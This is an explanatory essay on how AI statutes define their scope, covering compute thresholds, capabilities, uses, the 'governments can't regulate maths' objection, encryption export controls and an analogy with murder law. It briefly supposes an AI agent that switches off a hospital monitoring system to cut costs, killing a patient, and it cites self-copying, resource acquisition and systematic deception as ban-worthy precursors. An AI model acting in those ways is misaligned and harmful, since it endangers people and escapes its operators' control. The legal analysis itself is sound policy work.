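# How AI laws describe what they regulate: techniques, computing power, capabilities and uses

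## What AI is made of and what a law can describe

Artificial intelligence (AI) law deals with computer systems that can write, translate, recognise faces or rank job applicants. The European Union and several American states have passed AI statutes since 2024. Each statute has to define which systems or people it applies to, and lawmakers have used quite different criteria. Some use the amount of computation that went into building a system. Others use what the system can do, what it is used for, or the size of the company behind it. The choice determines who has to comply, and it affects how much harmless computing the law covers and how easily a determined developer can avoid being covered.

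### From weights to a chatbot

A modern AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, plus instructions for doing arithmetic with them. The weights belong to a neural network, a structure loosely inspired by the brain in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Each weight sets the strength of one connection between units, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

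When somebody types a question, the computer converts the words into numbers, arranges those numbers in a table and multiplies a table of weights by it. The mathematical name for such a table is a matrix. Take weights with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and inputs with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). For each entry of the result, the computer pairs a row of weights with a column of inputs, multiplies the pairs and adds up:

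- top left: 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19
- top right: 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22
- bottom left: 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43
- bottom right: 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50

That makes eight multiplications and four additions, or 12 operations. The number of operations grows quickly with the size of the tables. Multiplying two tables that each have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes about two trillion. Between multiplications, the network applies a simple nonlinear function to the results, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without that step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication, and the network could learn very little.

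Developers start with random weights and improve them by a procedure called gradient descent, rather than choosing them by hand. The computer makes a prediction, measures the error, calculates which direction each weight must move to reduce it, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. Suppose a model has one weight, 3, and the input is 2. The output is 3 × 2 = 6, but the right answer is 10, so the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, and the minus sign means that raising the weight lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 3.8, the output becomes 7.6, and the squared error drops to 5.76. After enough repetitions, the weight settles near 5. For a chatbot, the prediction is usually the next word of a text, and the computer adjusts billions of weights at once.

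Developers build AI systems in stages. The first, pre-training, uses the most computation and trains a model on an enormous collection of text and other material. According to Bengio and colleagues, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers train the model further on narrower data, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. They then build a system around the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. Deployment makes the system available to users. Each answer then requires more computation, which engineers call inference, and using more of it on a hard question often improves the answer. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages, so a statute that refers to "the developer" may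 need to specify which one it means.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The example above took 12 FLOP. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, an explainer from an American think tank, compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

Engineers estimate the total computation needed to train a typical model by multiplying the number of weights by the number of words (strictly, word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. The six comes from the operations each weight requires for each word, which are one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its guess, and four more to work out the adjustments. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 15 trillion words takes an estimated 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 45 followed by 24 zeros.

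FLOP per second measures how fast a computer performs arithmetic operations, whereas FLOP is the total number it performs. A slow computer can reach any total if it runs long enough.

Total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse. In September 2024 the Associated Press did so in a story that ABC News ran as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*. The story described a reporting requirement that President Biden had created by executive order in 2023 for models above 10^26 operations, but it gave the figure as 100 septillion "calculations each second". The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), uses both units within a few lines of each other. It sets a threshold of 10^26 total operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters, which are large groups of linked machines in one data centre. A cluster just big enough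 to report would therefore need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, at full speed to train a model just big enough to report. On the AP's reading, the order would have concerned machines a million times faster than that cluster.

Specialists make this mistake too. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a careful paper for the Carnegie Endowment, puts "per second" after the same figure when describing a Californian bill. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" is a plural and "FLOPS" is often a rate. The word "compute" is ambiguous as well. Bengio and colleagues use it for computing resources in general, but warn that it can also mean a processor's speed or the hardware itself. A statute that uses the term "computing power" is clear only if it also gives the unit.

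### One chatbot, eight descriptions

Suppose a company trains a chatbot and sells access to it, and an employer uses the chatbot to sort job applications. All the descriptions below apply to the chatbot at the same time.

| Level | The chatbot at this level | Whom or what a law at this level might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 30,000 specialised chips in one data centre | Owners of large computing clusters |
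| Arithmetic operation | 3 × 5, and the like, over and over | Anyone who multiplies matrices by computer |
| Technique | A neural network trained by gradient descent | Systems built by machine learning |
| Total training operations | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Models above a stated total |
| Ability | Writes working software, explains laboratory methods | Models that can break into computer networks unaided |
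| Use | Ranks job applications | Software that helps decide whom to hire |
| Harm | Qualified applicants lose out because of their race | Whoever causes unlawful discrimination |
| Company | A developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue | Developers above a stated revenue |

Most of these levels already have a corresponding law or bill. The 2023 order worked partly at the level of the chip, through its rule on clusters. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, described harms such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage; the governor vetoed it in 2024. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, gives examples at two other levels. Colorado's 2024 statute defines "high-risk" systems by their use in consequential decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. California's later law on advanced models puts heavier duties on developers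 with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Nobody seems to have proposed a law about the single multiplication, although people who object that governments are regulating mathematics sometimes imply that one exists.

The Institute for Law & AI, in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, groups the possible elements of a definition differently, into technical inputs, measures of capability, the context of deployment and "epistemic elements", which roughly means what people know or don't know about a model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give an example of this last group when they quote the European Commission as justifying its threshold for computing operations partly on the ground that nobody yet understands the models above it well enough.

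A description at one level does not determine the description at another. The chips in the example could also run a weather forecast. A chatbot and a model of protein structures could take the same number of training operations and have almost no abilities in common. An ability to explain laboratory methods is useful to both a student and a poisoner. A harmful use also does not require a particular technology, since an employer can discriminate with a spreadsheet or with no computer at all. Two lawmakers who worry about the same danger will therefore draw different boundaries if one describes operations and the other describes uses.

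### Being covered and having to do something

A law's trigger is the fact that brings somebody under it, and its duties are what that person must then do. The two can describe AI at different levels. In the 2023 order, the trigger for models was a count of arithmetic operations. The duties were to tell the government about training plans, the security around the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately probe a model for dangerous behaviour. Some of those tests concerned the model's abilities, such as whether it made biological weapons easier to obtain.

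Under the 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, crossing the computing threshold triggered reporting requirements. It did not make a model illegal or officially dangerous, though critics of such thresholds often write as if it were a verdict on the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports this modest role for a count of operations, but argues that the count should not set the conditions on which a risky activity may go ahead, because tests of ability and estimates of risk are better suited to that decision.

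Much of the disagreement about laws for the most advanced models is about triggers, the conditions that bring a model or company under the law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international schemes by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the schemes converge on duties such as assessing a model's dangerous capabilities and reducing the risk of catastrophe, but diverge on what to govern. Triggers can be debated separately from duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, want a trigger based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research, and deliberately endorse no particular set of duties to go with it.

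### Rules, standards and the speed limit

Lawmakers also have to decide how exact a law should be. A speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour is a bright-line rule, which a driver can check against the speedometer. "Drive at a speed that is reasonable in the conditions" is an open standard. It can allow for fog, children and bad brakes, but the driver cannot be certain what speed it required until a police officer or judge has applied it to that journey.

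In *Rules Versus Standards*, the classic economic treatment, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to write because somebody has to decide their content in advance. Standards take more work afterwards, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts judging what they did. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than to follow a standard whose content is decided only after they have acted.

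The drawback of the simple rule is that it fits edge cases badly. A speed limit is meant to keep people from getting hurt, and it uses speed as a proxy for that danger because speed is easy to measure. The rule is over-inclusive when it covers cases that do no harm, such as a driver who breaks the limit by doing 60 on an empty, straight road at dawn and endangers almost nobody. It is also under-inclusive, because it misses dangerous cases like that of a driver who obeys the limit but may kill someone by doing 45 past a school in thick fog.

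Kaplow argues, again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), that how detailed a law is and when that detail is decided are separate matters, so a rule need not fit worse than a standard. For example, a legislature could write a speed rule with different limits for rain, fog and school hours. It would fit better than a single limit and still be a rule, though it would be longer and harder for drivers to remember.

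The number of training operations is the best-known proxy in AI law. According to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this number is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and it correlates closely with ability among models of a given type. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that ability is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, so the operation count is two steps removed from risk. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object that rules of this kind will always be both over- and under-inclusive. That is true, but it is also true of speed limits, and even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticise the operation count, concede that the law uses proxies all the time. It matters more how closely a proxy tracks the danger, and for how long. Driving at 60 kilometres per hour is about as dangerous today as it was thirty years ago, but the ability a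 developer can get from a fixed number of operations changes whenever somebody finds a more efficient method.

Kaplow's analysis does not obviously favour bright-line rules here. Millions of people drive every day, so the effort of working out a speed limit is tiny per driver. By contrast, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies building the most advanced systems at five to ten, few enough that a regulator could plausibly examine each one. But bright lines also let companies know in advance how the law will treat them. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn have doubts about counting FLOP, yet they think that a qualitative test with several parts would create enough uncertainty to chill innovation.

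Choosing how exact a law should be is also separate from choosing its level of description. Revenue above $500 million is a bright line about companies, while "consequential decision" is closer to a standard about uses. A law can describe ability either way. A statute could name a score on a particular test, but the Center for Data Innovation notes that the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. A model that meets this definition this year may no longer meet it two years later, even if the model hasn't changed.

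## The objection that governments cannot regulate mathematics

Some critics think the whole search for the right description is a mistake, because underneath every description there is only arithmetic. Their slogan is that governments can't regulate maths. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems consist of common mathematical operations, chiefly matrix multiplication and gradient descent.
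2. Those operations are public knowledge and run on any computer.
3. So a law on AI must either restrict ordinary computing or fail.

The first two statements are more or less true. The conclusion is harder to judge because "can't" may mean that nobody could write such a law without banning multiplication, that nobody could enforce it, or that a government would have no right to try. People who use the slogan tend to switch between these meanings, and a good argument for one often doesn't support another.

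### Personal computers and released models

The computer scientist Togelius (2023) makes this objection in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*. He writes that today's most impressive systems vary but mostly rely on gradient descent and large matrix multiplications, which is high-school or first-year college mathematics that billions of computers can do. If a law restricts one method, he argues, researchers will get the same ability from another, just as they have already found several unrelated ways to make a program plan. A limit on the number of weights would also fail, because a future system might consist of many small models exchanging messages, or store information in ordinary text and spreadsheets. An effective law would therefore need an agency with the power to monitor what people compute on their own laptops and phones, under a definition that kept changing. Togelius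 calls this prospect a nightmare and argues that freedom of speech includes a "freedom to compute".

This is an argument about enforcement and legitimacy. Togelius claims that an effective law would be intolerable, not that nobody could write one. He would still let governments regulate products such as credit scoring or cancer diagnosis according to what each product is for. He also believes that AI poses no credible threat to humanity's existence, so he sees no benefit to weigh against the surveillance. A reader who took the threat seriously could accept most of his argument and still find it difficult to choose between the surveillance and the risk.

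Despite the broad title of *Politicians can't change math*, the AI researcher Howard (2024) argues only that nobody can guarantee that a released model will stay harmless, because whoever downloads it can change the weights. He was criticising California's bill SB 1047. As he read it in June 2024, the bill would have required developers to swear, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even if other people altered up to 25% of its weights. He says that changing less than 0.1% is enough to transform a model's behaviour. He compares the requirement to holding a microwave manufacturer responsible for ovens that customers have rebuilt.

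If Howard is right, no honest developer could release a model under that version of the bill. That is a serious objection to one of the bill's duties, but it doesn't address what should trigger regulation, and a legislature can require less than a guarantee. Howard suggests making developers responsible for models that nobody has modified, or regulating use instead of development.

### The White House meeting

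Much of the slogan's fame comes from a story the investor Marc Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, about a meeting with Biden administration officials. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he met them that May and came away believing that they wanted a couple of cooperative companies to run the whole field. He said they told him outright not to fund AI start-ups. In a January 2025 interview quoted by the website Mind Matters, he said he had asked how they could possibly control the technology. By his account, they replied, "We classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War", and said the government would do the same to maths or AI if it needed to.

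His business partner Ben Horowitz gave his own account in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). Horowitz recalls arguing that regulating models means outlawing maths, either by banning parts of it or by limiting how much of it people may do. He says the official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and cited the secrecy around nuclear physics in the 1940s.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this story. The two people who tell it are partners in the same firm, so they are not independent witnesses, and TechCrunch pointed out that nobody knew whom Andreessen had met or how the others present would remember the meetings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed part of the story. When Weiss asked him about a plan to allow only a few AI companies, he answered "I don't think it's true", as Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI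 regulation* reports. He said he had been in a room with the administration and other companies and had never heard anything like it. His answer doesn't address the remark about classifying mathematics, which nobody outside Andreessen's firm seems to have confirmed or denied. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, brought the story up again in March 2026, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026).

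The Biden administration's best-known controls were on hardware. Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, describes them in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026) as restrictions on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

Horowitz thinks nuclear secrecy achieved nothing, since the Soviet Union got the bomb anyway. Togelius considers nuclear arms control a success, and explains it by the need for uranium, special centrifuges, billions of dollars and thousands of people. They may both be right. The knowledge did leak, and Togelius says that anyone can now find a basic bomb design online, but a design alone isn't enough to build a bomb. The controls that lasted were on materials and machinery. Whether similar controls could work for AI depends largely on whether building a dangerous system requires anything comparable to uranium or centrifuges.

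### Harmless sums and harmful machines

An AI is a physical machine whose workings people can describe mathematically, and it can affect the world once its outputs reach human readers or a robot's motors. To conclude that a machine which only does sums must be harmless, because a sum such as 3 × 5 = 15 is harmless, is to commit the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts. *Aren't AIs "just math"?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, replies that calling an AI "just math" is like calling a human being "just biochemistry". That description is accurate in a sense, but humans still landed on the Moon and invented nuclear weapons.

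This reply shows that harmless parts don't guarantee a harmless whole, but a spreadsheet consists of the same operations as a chatbot, and most spreadsheets are harmless. A law therefore needs some other fact to tell the two apart. It can name an act, such as rejecting job applicants because of their race, much as a murder statute prohibits killing without describing the physics. Or it can name a large physical undertaking, such as running 30,000 specialised chips for weeks. The second kind of law does in a sense limit how much maths people can do, as Horowitz would presumably object, but laws often treat different amounts of the same thing differently. For example, a depot holding a million litres of petrol needs permits that a household with a can in the garage does not.

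An order the American government issued in June 2026 may have been unwise, but it made clear which AI models it covered with little mention of mathematics. It directed Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from everyone else in real time, so it shut both models off worldwide, according to the newsletter post *YOU CANNOT BAN MATH, SOFTWARE, OR PHYSICS* (guillermopower, 2026). Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that Mythos was back on a limited basis by the end of the month.

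The newsletter's better complaint is that the order was futile. Sixteen days after it, the Chinese company Zhipu reported a model that came close to Mythos at finding software bugs, and an American directive to Anthropic could not prevent that. This objection is about enforcement and does not depend on AI being mathematics.

### What "any computer" can do

Any computer can multiply matrices, but a home computer would take far too long to do all the multiplications needed to train a large chatbot. The example chatbot takes 4.5 × 10^25 operations to train. A good home computer with a gaming graphics card might manage 100 trillion (10^14) operations per second, so it would need 4.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 14,000 years. Togelius suggests that many personal computers could share the work, and in theory 14,000 of them would finish in about a year. That generously assumes that they could exchange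 data as fast as chips in the same building and that each could hold its share of the model in fast memory.

So the second premise is true of a single operation, but it is currently false of training a system like this one. Large training runs need chips that few companies make, along with buildings and electricity, and inspectors can find all of these.

Governments might not do the inspecting well. Buchanan says the best argument against the chip controls, which he never heard at the time, was that the government couldn't enforce them, because companies would buy through subsidiaries and the responsible bureau in the Commerce Department is chronically short of money. He doesn't accept the argument, but his interviewer, Jordan Schneider, noted that exports of chipmaking equipment had doubled after the controls began.

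### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has already tried to control encryption, a branch of applied mathematics, so we can test the objection against history. Encryption scrambles readable text using an algorithm, which is a mathematical procedure, and a key, which works like a password. Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption software as a munition that nobody could export without a licence. President Clinton then moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Export Administration set new limits in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

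The bureau set its limits largely by key length. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of possible keys and the time an eavesdropper needs to try them all. The times below are for a machine that tries a billion keys per second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Export under the 1996 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | Mass-market software could go free after a single review |
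| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years | Allowed until the end of 1998 if the maker committed itself to key recovery |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years | Case-by-case licence, unless the product had key recovery |

Key recovery meant a built-in way for officials with legal authority to read a message without the user's knowledge. Canada was exempt from the licence requirement. Companies took the limits seriously. Netscape, which Andreessen had co-founded, shipped a browser with 128-bit encryption to Americans and one with 40-bit encryption to everyone else, guillermopower recalls.

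The rule regulated mathematical software by what it did and how strong its encryption was, without banning any equation. In the order behind the rule, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) justified the controls by the software's "functional capacity" rather than its informational value.

The law drew some odd distinctions, though. A printed book of encryption code needed no licence, but the same code on a floppy disk did, and the bureau reserved the right to control printed pages that a scanner could read. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had already found another odd distinction in the State Department's rules. They covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which reduce any input to a short output that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. Partly to show that this distinction was absurd, Bernstein wrote Snuffle,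 a program less than four printed pages long that turned a hash function into an encryption system.

The State Department told him he would need a licence to publish the program, a plain-English version of it, and the academic paper with his equations. In 1995, after he sued, it dropped its claim over the paper but kept its claim over the working code. This case is the strongest support for the slogan in this history, because a government did assert control over published mathematics for a time.

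### Whether code is speech

Bernstein's lawsuit challenged the legitimacy of the export rules. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges took his side. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, much as mathematicians use equations. If the government required mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations, courts would certainly examine that as a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication, which American law almost never allows. The export rules failed that examination because officials had unlimited discretion, an application could sit with the President indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal.

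Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow. It didn't hold that all software is expression, and it left open the status of object code, the version that a machine executes. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption code was more like a tool than a text, because most people who receive it want to use it rather than read it.

The opinion is no longer precedent, because the court withdrew it later that year (IT Law Wiki, *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*). Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, brought a second case. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the constitution protects source code as speech. It added that courts should consider the code's function when they weigh a regulation, and that national security can outweigh the interest in free exchange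 if the government shows that the harms are real. The Sixth Circuit then sent the case back without deciding whether the controls were lawful, because the Commerce Department had just rewritten them.

By this reasoning, the free-speech objection is strongest against a rule that makes researchers ask permission before publishing papers or source code, and it looks much weaker against a duty to report a large training run. Model weights are a harder case. Like object code, they are mainly for machines to execute, but researchers also study and share them, and neither court ruled on anything similar. Other countries' constitutions may lead to different answers.

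### When the machinery is small

The controls mostly ended in January 2000, just over three years after the Commerce Department took them over. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to private users almost everywhere, usually after a technical review. Programmers could post open-source code online if they told the bureau where it was. Many sales to foreign governments still required a licence, and the restrictions on seven states that the US government accused of supporting terrorism remained. That October, the bureau stopped treating government buyers differently from private ones in the European Union and eight other countries.

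Clinton's 1996 order had applied controls even where foreign companies sold comparable products, which suggests that officials already saw the difficulty. The controls did restrain American companies, but a program that fits on four pages and runs on any computer is extremely hard to keep inside a border.

A frontier training run is much easier to regulate than Snuffle, but a finished model is not. At two bytes per weight, the example chatbot takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Once a developer has published the weights, a government trying to stop people from copying or altering them would face the same problem it had in the 1990s. It would have to act before publication or deal with what people do with the model afterwards.

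Togelius's warning would apply in full if somebody could train a dangerous system on ordinary computers. A ban on training would then have to cover those computers, and a government would have to choose between the surveillance he describes and leaving the training unregulated. Given the figure of 14,000 years, that is some way off for the example chatbot, but training costs are falling, and a much smaller system could be dangerous.

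## The comparison with the law of murder

A bullet and cyanide kill by different mechanisms, and a murder statute covers both without describing either. It specifies a result (a death), a victim (a human being) and a state of mind (malice), so it applies to every way of causing that death, including ways nobody had thought of when the legislature voted. By the same reasoning, a statute on AI could specify a use, an ability or a harm without mentioning matrix multiplication or gradient descent.

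Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, but similar ones exist. In Quartz's *To regulate AI, lawmakers must define it and that’s hard*, the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry argues that laws should address what comes out of AI systems instead of what goes into the algorithms. For example, the law could act on evidence that a hiring tool discriminated against an applicant. Apolitical's *Defining artificial intelligence for regulation* goes further and calls the debate over what counts as "AI" irrelevant to legislators.

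If the comparison works, it answers the claim that nobody could write an AI law without banning multiplication. It doesn't help with enforcement.

### The wording of two murder statutes

The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines murder as "the unlawful killing of a human being with malice aforethought". Section 187 of the California Penal Code uses the same definition, except that the victim may also be a fetus. Neither definition mentions a weapon. Malice is a less precise idea than death, since under section 188 of the California code it exists when somebody deliberately intends to kill, but also when the circumstances of the killing "show an abandoned and malignant heart".

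California's definition of murder goes back to the state's first murder statute, in 1850, according to the state supreme court's opinion in *People v. Brown* (Groban, 2023). Since then people have invented dynamite, nerve gas and armed drones, and California has not had to redefine murder for any of them. The same definition would cover someone who killed today by tampering with the software in a victim's insulin pump.

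Murder statutes do name some techniques, but they use them to sort murders into degrees. In 1850 the only penalty for murder in California was death. In 1856 the legislature divided the crime into two degrees and kept the death penalty for the first. The first degree covered murder by poison, lying in wait or torture, along with "any other kind" of deliberate and premeditated killing. The list, in section 189 of the California Penal Code, now also includes explosives, weapons of mass destruction, armour-piercing ammunition and shooting at somebody from a motor vehicle. The federal statute has a shorter list, which begins with poison.

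These lists only determine the degree of murder. A killer whose method is missing from them has still committed murder, and the catch-all phrase makes it first-degree murder if the killer planned it. An AI law that applied only to listed techniques would be much more fragile, because a developer who used an unlisted technique would escape the law altogether.

Even when used only to grade murders, the list was applied to a case it didn't fit. Heather Brown, who was using heroin, gave birth in a hotel room, and her daughter died on the fifth day of her life. Prosecutors charged Brown with first-degree murder on the theory that she had poisoned the baby through her breast milk. The trial judge told the jurors that malice and the use of poison were enough for first-degree murder, whether or not Brown had planned anything. They convicted her, and she was sentenced to 25 years to life.

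The supreme court reversed that conviction in 2023. As Groban explains, the legislature had listed poison because it regarded poisoning as a kind of premeditated killing. Poison was a very good proxy for planning, since in a typical poisoning case nobody doubts that the killer planned it, but Brown's case involved poison without planning. Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant deliberately gave the poison, intending to kill or to cause an injury likely to kill.

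### How courts apply the words

The phrase "abandoned and malignant heart" is too vague for a jury to apply on its own, so courts have broken it into questions. The judge in Brown's trial told the jurors that implied malice required four findings: that she intentionally committed an act, that its natural consequences were dangerous to human life, that she knew this at the time, and that she acted with conscious disregard for life.

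Federal courts do the same with the federal murder statute. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *16.1 Murder—First Degree (18 U.S.C. § 1111)*, a model jury instruction, lists the elements as a killing, malice and premeditation, none of which concerns the method. Premeditation requires that the killer had enough time after forming the intent to be fully conscious of it and to have considered the killing.

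Prosecutors use this abstract wording routinely. TRAC, a service that compiles federal enforcement data, counted 112 prosecutions and 93 convictions under the federal murder section in the 2026 fiscal year, up to June. These are a small share of American murder cases, most of which go to state courts. When lawyers argue about the definition, they usually argue about the victim or the state of mind. The Supreme Court of California, for instance, considered whether somebody could murder a fetus without knowing of the danger to it.

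So abstract wording is normal, courts can apply it, and a new method of killing needs no new law. An AI law still should not be vague. A former regulatory lawyer, writing for the Good Science Project, argues that a careful and narrow definition may be the most important part of any regulation. In the lawyer's view, loose definitions cause lawsuits that delay everything until the courts produce the definition the legislature should have written.

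"The killing of a human being" is abstract because it leaves out the method, but it is hardly vague. "Malice" is vague, but it works because judges have settled its meaning over centuries of murder cases. A law against AI catastrophes would ideally never be broken, so courts would have no cases in which to refine its wording. The legislature or a regulator would therefore have to clarify more of it in advance.

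### Before anybody has died

A homicide investigation normally begins with a body, but federal law also punishes attempted murder, which lets the police step in while the victim is still alive. At that stage, what the law can do depends on what the suspect intended.

| | Nobody has died | Somebody has died |
|---|---|---|
| **The person meant to kill** | Attempted murder: up to 20 years | Murder: a term of years, life or death |
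| **The person was careless** | No homicide offence | Involuntary manslaughter: up to 8 years |

The federal code also punishes attempted manslaughter, but an attempt requires intent, so the offence covers somebody who tries to kill in the heat of a quarrel but not somebody who merely takes a foolish risk.

A company that carelessly builds a dangerous AI model that has so far hurt nobody belongs in the bottom left cell. Legislatures regulate careless people before anyone dies, but they use other kinds of law, such as speed limits, fire codes and rules on storing petrol. Many of these laws are written in terms of something an inspector can measure. A preventive AI law therefore resembles a speed limit more than a murder statute.

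How much this matters depends on the harm. An applicant rejected by a biased hiring program can sue, and a court can award money or order the employer to reconsider the application. Waiting for the harm is unfair to the first victims, but the law can still provide a remedy. Waiting makes much less sense when the harm is an engineered epidemic.

### When nobody intended it

Malice is also hard to find in many of the cases that worry people about AI. *Not Regulating AI Is Still a Regulatory Choice* (Willems, 2026) discusses *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a lawsuit against the publisher of a manual for murderers. A federal appeals court let the claims go ahead after the publisher took the unusual step of agreeing, for the purposes of the case, that it had intended to assist murderers and that the book had assisted the killings in question. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot would rarely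 have such an intention, let alone admit it, and Willems notes that a provider doesn't automatically become an accomplice because its product is useful to a criminal.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, make the problem harder. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that agents will be increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them. For example, a hospital manager might tell an agent to cut costs, and a patient might die because the agent switches off a monitoring system. Neither the manager nor the developer wanted anybody to die. The agent might have worked out exactly what would happen, but the law imposes duties on persons, and an agent isn't one. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says that telling AIs to follow the law is at present a bit like telling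 cows to follow it.

The manager or the developer might still be liable for carelessness. But the murder statute would probably apply to nobody, even though what happened fits its definition of the result exactly. An AI law can avoid this gap by not requiring intention, as many safety laws do, but it then shares only part of murder law's structure.

### Knowing that it has happened

Death is usually easy to recognise, though its cause can be less clear. Nobody had to argue about whether Brown's daughter had died, but Brown first told the police that she might have accidentally suffocated the child in her sleep, and the prosecutor called several witnesses to testify about possible causes.

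With AI, people can miss the result itself. A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection, and the discrimination may show up only when somebody compares thousands of decisions. A dangerous ability can be even harder to see, because a model that could help somebody make a weapon looks the same from outside as one that couldn't until somebody tests it or uses it for that purpose.

Even with a good abstract definition, an AI statute could therefore fail because nobody has the evidence to apply it. The statute may also need to require records or tests, which the definition of murder does not.

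### Fuzzy definitions and a ban on AGI

The fullest argument about how much error is acceptable in such a law took place on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. It concerned a possible ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can match or exceed people at almost any intellectual task. A writer called TsviBT had asked whether it mattered that AGI is hard to define, given that laws often work despite fuzzy definitions. TsviBT gave murder as one example, because a court has to decide what a killer intended and nobody can observe an intention directly.

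A lawyer posting as Katalina replied in September 2025 with *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. Katalina argues that if a court confuses murder with manslaughter, the result is tragic but society survives, whereas it might not survive a mistake about AGI. Katalina also argues that a ban covering "whatever could lead to human extinction" can't be enforced after that outcome occurs, because no court would be left to enforce it.

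Katalina also doubts that the penalties would be comparable. Murderers go to prison, whereas an AGI ban would probably resemble the EU's AI Act, under which companies mostly face fines that they can treat as a business expense. Katalina proposes banning measurable precursors, the conditions that make a catastrophe possible, and holding companies strictly liable for them, whatever they intended. Examples include an AI system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive systematically. Training computation above a set limit could also count as a precursor, but Katalina considers such limits blunt and expects companies to work around them.

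The point about timing seems right. The case for crisp definitions is weaker, and Katalina's main example counts against it. Katalina observes that multinationals avoid tax by going right up to the legal line, and can prove with audited accounts that they never crossed it. But that is a way of exploiting precise rules. A commenter who works in Tokyo made the same objection. According to the commenter, Japan's tax authority keeps some lines deliberately vague and penalises companies that violate the spirit of the law, and it publishes answers to companies' questions to guide honest taxpayers but doesn't let anyone use those answers as a loophole. Katalina answered that companies would move their most dangerous work to countries with looser rules. They might, but they could do that under a precise rule too.

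A precise line in the wrong place is as bad as a vague one if a single missed case could be fatal. Another commenter brought up the former American ban on "assault weapons", which Katalina had praised for listing specific models and features, such as magazines holding more than ten rounds. The commenter thought the magazine limit made sense but that much of the list was about whether a gun looked military. More powerful hunting rifles remained legal. The ban was clear, but the commenter thought it had little to do with reducing gun deaths.

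One reader pointed out that most proposals for an AGI ban already refer to chips or training computation, and that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes forbidding people to own more than eight top-end chips. Katalina agreed that the original claim had been too broad and was really about how campaigners talk. Someone else suggested starting with a definition that is obviously too wide and narrowing it as knowledge improves, because searching for a perfect one takes time. Such a definition would cover many systems it shouldn't in order to miss fewer that it should, which is roughly the reverse of how criminal law treats a doubtful case.

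### Eight kilograms of plutonium

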